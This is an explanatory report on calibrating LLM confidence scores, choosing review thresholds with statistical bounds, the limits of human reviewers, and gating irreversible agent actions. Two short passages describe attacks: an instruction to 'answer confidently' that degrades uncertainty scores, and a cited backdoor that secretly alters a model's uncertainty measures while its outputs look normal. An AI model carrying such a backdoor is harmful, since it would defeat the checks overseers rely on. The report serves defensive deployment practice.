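To calibrate a score, a team grades a random sample of its own outputs and fits a curve from scores to accuracy. Isotonic regression finds the best-fitting curve that never goes down. Suppose three equally large groups of outputs have scores near 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and their accuracies are 80%, 76% and 95%. Accuracy falls from the first group to the second, so isotonic regression merges them and gives both 78%. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of every score by a single fitted number, T. If T is 2, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.91.

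Fitting a temperature on a small graded set can make calibration worse. Li and colleagues fitted temperatures for Jev, the decision model, separately on three tasks, using 32 graded pairs from JudgeBench and 64 from RewardBench. On new items, the scaled probabilities were much better than the originals for checking answers against evidence, but worse on both JudgeBench and RewardBench.

*Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2025) used isotonic regression with 100 graded answers to put 19 scores on a common scale before combining them. A set of that size can correct scores that are far too high, but it is too small to estimate error rates near 1% precisely. If 3% of the outputs in a group are wrong, a sample of 100 from that group will contain no errors about one time in 20. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, a team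 needs to grade 299 outputs from the group and find no errors.

Free text is even harder. DNV's *A Practical Guide to Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, written for industries such as shipping and energy, warns that most calibration methods work best on structured tasks such as multiple choice, which have a single right answer.

### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

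A team can account for the size of its graded set by using an upper confidence bound on the error rate instead of the measured rate. If a threshold accepts 200 graded outputs and 4 are wrong, the measured error rate is 2%. The true rate could plausibly be higher, and the Clopper–Pearson method gives a 95% upper bound of 4.5%. With 40 errors in 2,000 accepted outputs, the measured rate is still 2%, but the bound is 2.6%. The team then picks the threshold that accepts the most outputs while keeping the bound below its target.

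Li and colleagues measured how much a similar precaution helps. In their cascade, Jev picks the better of two answers and passes uncertain cases to GPT-6. They wanted to lose no more than two points of accuracy compared with GPT-6 alone, and used about 100 graded pairs to choose the threshold for passing a case on. The real loss exceeded two points about 45% of the time when they relied on the loss measured on those pairs, and about 5% of the time when they used a confidence bound. In a live test on 570 new pairs, the thresholds chosen with the bound matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly, but the cascade sent 74% of the pairs to GPT-6 and saved only a quarter of the cost of using GPT-6 alone.

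*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) applies upper bounds to an LLM judge that checks factual answers. The judge first gives a verdict from memory. Its uncertainty is the entropy of its probabilities for "True" and "False", which takes no extra call to compute. If the uncertainty is low enough, the system accepts the verdict. Otherwise it searches the web, adds the top three results to the prompt and asks the judge again. If the judge is still too uncertain, the system abstains, and in practice a person would take over.

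They tested four judges with 4 to 14 billion parameters on answers from two models, using 2,000 questions from each of four datasets. They used half the questions to choose the two uncertainty thresholds and the other half to test them, and repeated this with 100 random splits. The average error rate among accepted verdicts stayed at or below the target in every combination.

The table shows the percentage of verdicts the system accepted when Qwen3-8B was both the answering model and the judge. The number after each slash comes from a stricter version.

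| Target error rate | TriviaQA | Google search questions | PopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 10% | 63 / 1 | 2 / 0 | 87 / 0 | 4 / 0 |
| 15% | 91 / 64 | 24 / 0 | 100 / 93 | 49 / 0 |
| 20% | 100 / 93 | 82 / 5 | 100 / 100 | 74 / 30 |

Only the stricter version has a full guarantee. The standard version tries up to a million pairs of thresholds and keeps the one that accepts the most verdicts, so it tends to pick a pair that looks good by luck. The stricter version corrects for this search, but it assumes the worst case, and Badshah and colleagues think a valid method could come much closer to the standard version's results. They found that the standard version controlled errors well in practice. But with a 20% target, the average error rate was typically about 18%, with a standard deviation of one or two points, so some individual splits probably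 went over 20%.

Neither version comes close to a 1% error rate. These judges are small, and a better one would let the system accept more verdicts at each target error rate. But a guarantee can't make a weak judge useful, because the system meets a strict target by accepting almost none of the judge's verdicts.

The graded set also has to be fairly large to limit abstentions. On HotpotQA with a 20% target error rate, the standard version accepted 74% of verdicts with 1,000 graded questions, 70% with 500 and 55% with 200. The error rate stayed below the target each time.

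Web evidence seems to account for less of the benefit than Badshah and colleagues suggest. On HotpotQA at the 20% target, the second prompt accepted 57% of verdicts even with no search results in it. They write that the methods without retrieval accepted at most 7%, but this is true only when the judge uses its memory once or reconsiders its own verdict. Much of the gain over the first prompt may therefore come from the wording of the second.

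The guarantee covers the judge's verdicts, so a wrongly rejected answer counts the same as a wrongly accepted one. A company that cares mainly about bad answers getting through should calculate the bound only on answers the judge approved. The guarantee also covers only the average error rate, so some outputs can be riskier than the limit. If 900 accepted outputs each have a 0.2% chance of being wrong and 100 each have a 7% chance, the average is below 1%, but the review rule with a 1% limit would still require people to check those 100.

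Badshah and colleagues say that any change to the task, the answering model or the judge requires new calibration. Changes in web search results mattered less. When they repeated the searches three months later, most of the top results were different pages or in a different order, but the error rates stayed below their targets.

### When the data or the prompts change

Bakman and colleagues tested how well thresholds carry over to new data. They chose each threshold on 500 graded answers to catch a target share of the errors, then measured the actual share it caught among 1,000 TriviaQA answers. The table shows the average gap between the target and actual shares in percentage points, over all targets from 0 to 100%. The column headings give the questions used to choose the thresholds.

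| Score | Llama 3 8B: trivia | Llama: Google searches | Llama: arithmetic | GPT-4o mini: trivia | GPT-4o mini: Google searches | GPT-4o mini: arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 3.5 | 6.5 | 7.3 | 6.0 | 2.9 | 4.5 |
| Token probability | 3.0 | 9.3 | 10.3 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Sampling agreement | 3.8 | 3.0 | 14.1 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| P(True) | 3.5 | 8.7 | 25.5 | 12.3 | 16.3 | 20.0 |
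| Stated confidence | 17.2 | 18.2 | 28.0 | 8.4 | 13.1 | 14.2 |
| Trained checker (LARS) | 3.5 | 11.7 | 13.0 | 4.8 | 12.5 | 28.9 |

With P(True), a threshold that a team chose on arithmetic to catch 80% of Llama's errors might catch only about 55% of them on trivia, or it might catch nearly all of them but raise many more false alarms. Semantic entropy was one of only three scores whose average gap from the target stayed below 10 points. This is an advantage for sampling, although sampling agreement was less stable. Stated confidence missed its target by 17 points for Llama even when the data did not change, probably because it takes so few values that many thresholds are unavailable.

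Li and colleagues found similar differences between tasks. To stay within half a point of GPT-6's accuracy, Jev could judge every RewardBench pair alone, but had to hand off 11% of the answers it checked against evidence and 90% of the JudgeBench pairs. A team that reads invoices and contracts should therefore set a separate threshold for each.

Small changes to a prompt had less effect. When Bakman and colleagues changed one or two letters in each question, or put three earlier questions and answers before it, most scores ranked answers about as well as before. But telling the model to answer confidently and avoid hesitation made many scores perform worse, particularly token-probability scores on GPT-4o mini. Scores based on agreement between samples were less affected. The researchers treat this instruction as an attack, but a company could easily cause the same problem by accident if it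 tells its customer service bot to sound confident. A team should recalibrate whenever it changes such instructions.

Attackers can also target uncertainty measures. DNV cites research in which a hidden backdoor changed a model's uncertainty measures without affecting its main outputs. Checking whether the answers look normal would not reveal this tampering.

Long answers are a bigger problem. Bakman and colleagues split answers to 50 questions from each of two datasets into claims and questioned the model again about each claim, much as Farquhar and colleagues did with biographies. The scores still performed clearly worse than on short answers, so a threshold set on short questions shouldn't be used to decide whether to release a report.

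### A test on cancer records

Some of the most useful evidence from medicine comes from *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication* (Oni, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026). Researchers at the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb took the records of 136 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and used GPT-5 mini to classify whether each change of treatment started a new "line of therapy", a stage of treatment that researchers use to find comparable patients. Clinicians had already judged the same changes.

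The model disagreed with the clinicians on 56 of 780 decisions, or 7%. But a patient's record is correct only if every decision in it is right, and roughly 30% of the patients had at least one error. The errors were concentrated in a few situations. The model was nearly always right when a patient switched to a different class of drug, but when a regimen was repeated after a break, it was often unclear whether the patient had resumed the old treatment or relapsed.

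Oni and colleagues calculate the chance of an error from clinicians' corrections in similar cases:

Chance of an error = (e + 4π) / (n + 4)

Here n is the number of similar decisions that clinicians have checked, e is how many of them they overturned, and π is a starting estimate based on how consistently clinicians decide such cases. If π is 0.2 and clinicians have overturned 3 of 6 similar decisions, the chance that the decision is wrong is 0.38. If they have overturned 30 of 60, it is 0.48, because the starting estimate now has little effect. The patient's score is the product of the chances that each decision is right. The method needs no extra model calls.

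In a simulation, clinicians reviewed the lowest-scoring patients first until only 5% of all patients still had an undetected error.

| How the system chose patients | Share reviewed |
|---|---|
| At random | 81.9% |
| Model's stated confidence | 62.2% |
| Clinicians' earlier corrections | 44.6% |
| Perfect score | 29.8% |

The model rated its confidence at least 8 out of 10 for 96% of the decisions, so a low total mainly meant the patient had a long history. The expected calibration error was 0.278 for stated confidence and 0.058 for the score based on corrections.

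Calibration also helps a team decide when to stop reviewing, because the team has to estimate how many errors remain in the unchecked records. With the score based on corrections, the estimated remaining error rate fell to 5% after clinicians had reviewed 56% of the patients. The true rate at that point was 2.1%, and it didn't exceed 5% in any of the 100 simulated groups. With stated confidence, the estimate didn't fall to 5% until clinicians had reviewed 84% of the patients.

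This is good evidence that a graded set from the application itself can be more useful than the model's rating of its own work. Oni and colleagues didn't test sampling or a separate judge, so their results don't show whether sampling would have done better. The cohort was small, and the simulation assumed that clinicians correct every error they review.

### How well reviewers catch errors

Human reviewers miss errors, especially when they have already seen a wrong answer. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists saw an AI's suggested rating while reading mammograms. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

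If invoice reviewers caught only 45.5% of errors, score A in the example above would lead to about 82 corrections instead of 180, and the limit for review would rise from 1% to 2.2%. Reading an invoice is easier than reading a mammogram, so r should be higher for invoices. A team can measure it by adding some outputs with known errors to the review queue.

Hiding doubtful answers from reviewers may help, but it can cause other mistakes. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians cases of acute respiratory failure, which can have several causes at once. An AI scored each possible cause from 0 to 100. For the conditions where the AI was mostly wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without its predictions and 50% of the time with them.

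For another group, the system withheld those predictions and told clinicians that the model deferred to them. This recovered part of the lost accuracy, but clinicians left significantly more patients without needed treatment than when they worked without AI. They may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. The system used the true diagnoses to decide what to withhold, so an imperfect trust score would probably help less.

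Explanations may not solve the problem either. *AI Consilium* (2026), which reviews trials of doctors working with AI, cites an earlier study by Jabbour in which visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased recommendations. It also cites two randomised trials in which doctors using AI did not automatically do better than the AI alone. The safety of sending an output to a person therefore depends on how well that person checks it. For invoices, a reviewer could type in the amount from the document before seeing the model's answer, which takes longer but prevents a wrong suggestion from influencing them.

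### Actions that can't be undone

An AI agent can transfer money or delete files by calling a function in another program. The trust score has to be computed before the call runs, because reviewing the call afterward can't restore a deleted file that had no backup.

In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026) tested how well uncertainty scores detect wrong function calls by eight open models with up to 12 billion parameters. Across four kinds of task combined, the probability the model assigned to the whole call had an average AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.72 for semantic entropy with ten samples and 0.68 for P(True). The gap between the first two is small, but these results show no benefit from drawing ten samples.

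A score with an AUROC of 0.76 is not reliable enough to be the only check before an irreversible action. If the scores of right and wrong calls follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that blocks 10% of the right calls would block only about 39% of the wrong ones. Blocking 95% of the wrong calls would mean also blocking about 74% of the right ones. Larger models make fewer errors, but a company still needs to test whether scores can detect the remaining ones.

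*GraphACM* (2026), which measures whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task, warns against using consistency alone to authorise consequential actions, since consistent behaviour can still be wrong or unsafe. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) points out that accurate failure prediction does not by itself make intervention effective. For example, stopping an agent halfway through a series of payments can leave the accounts in a worse state than letting it finish.

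A threshold that is strict enough for a single answer can also be far too loose for an agent, because agents take many steps. If each step has a 99% chance of being right and errors are independent, a 20-step task has only an 82% chance of having every step right.

When an error is expensive enough, the review rule requires more certainty than a graded set can provide. If a wrong transfer costs $50,000 and a check costs $5, the rule allows skipping the check only when the error rate is below 0.01%. To be 95% confident of that, a company would need about 30,000 graded transfers without a single error, all from the same task and the same model. Few companies have such a set, and the next model update would make it out of date. It is safer to have a person approve every such action, or to limit the damage with spending caps, backups and a delay during which someone can cancel.
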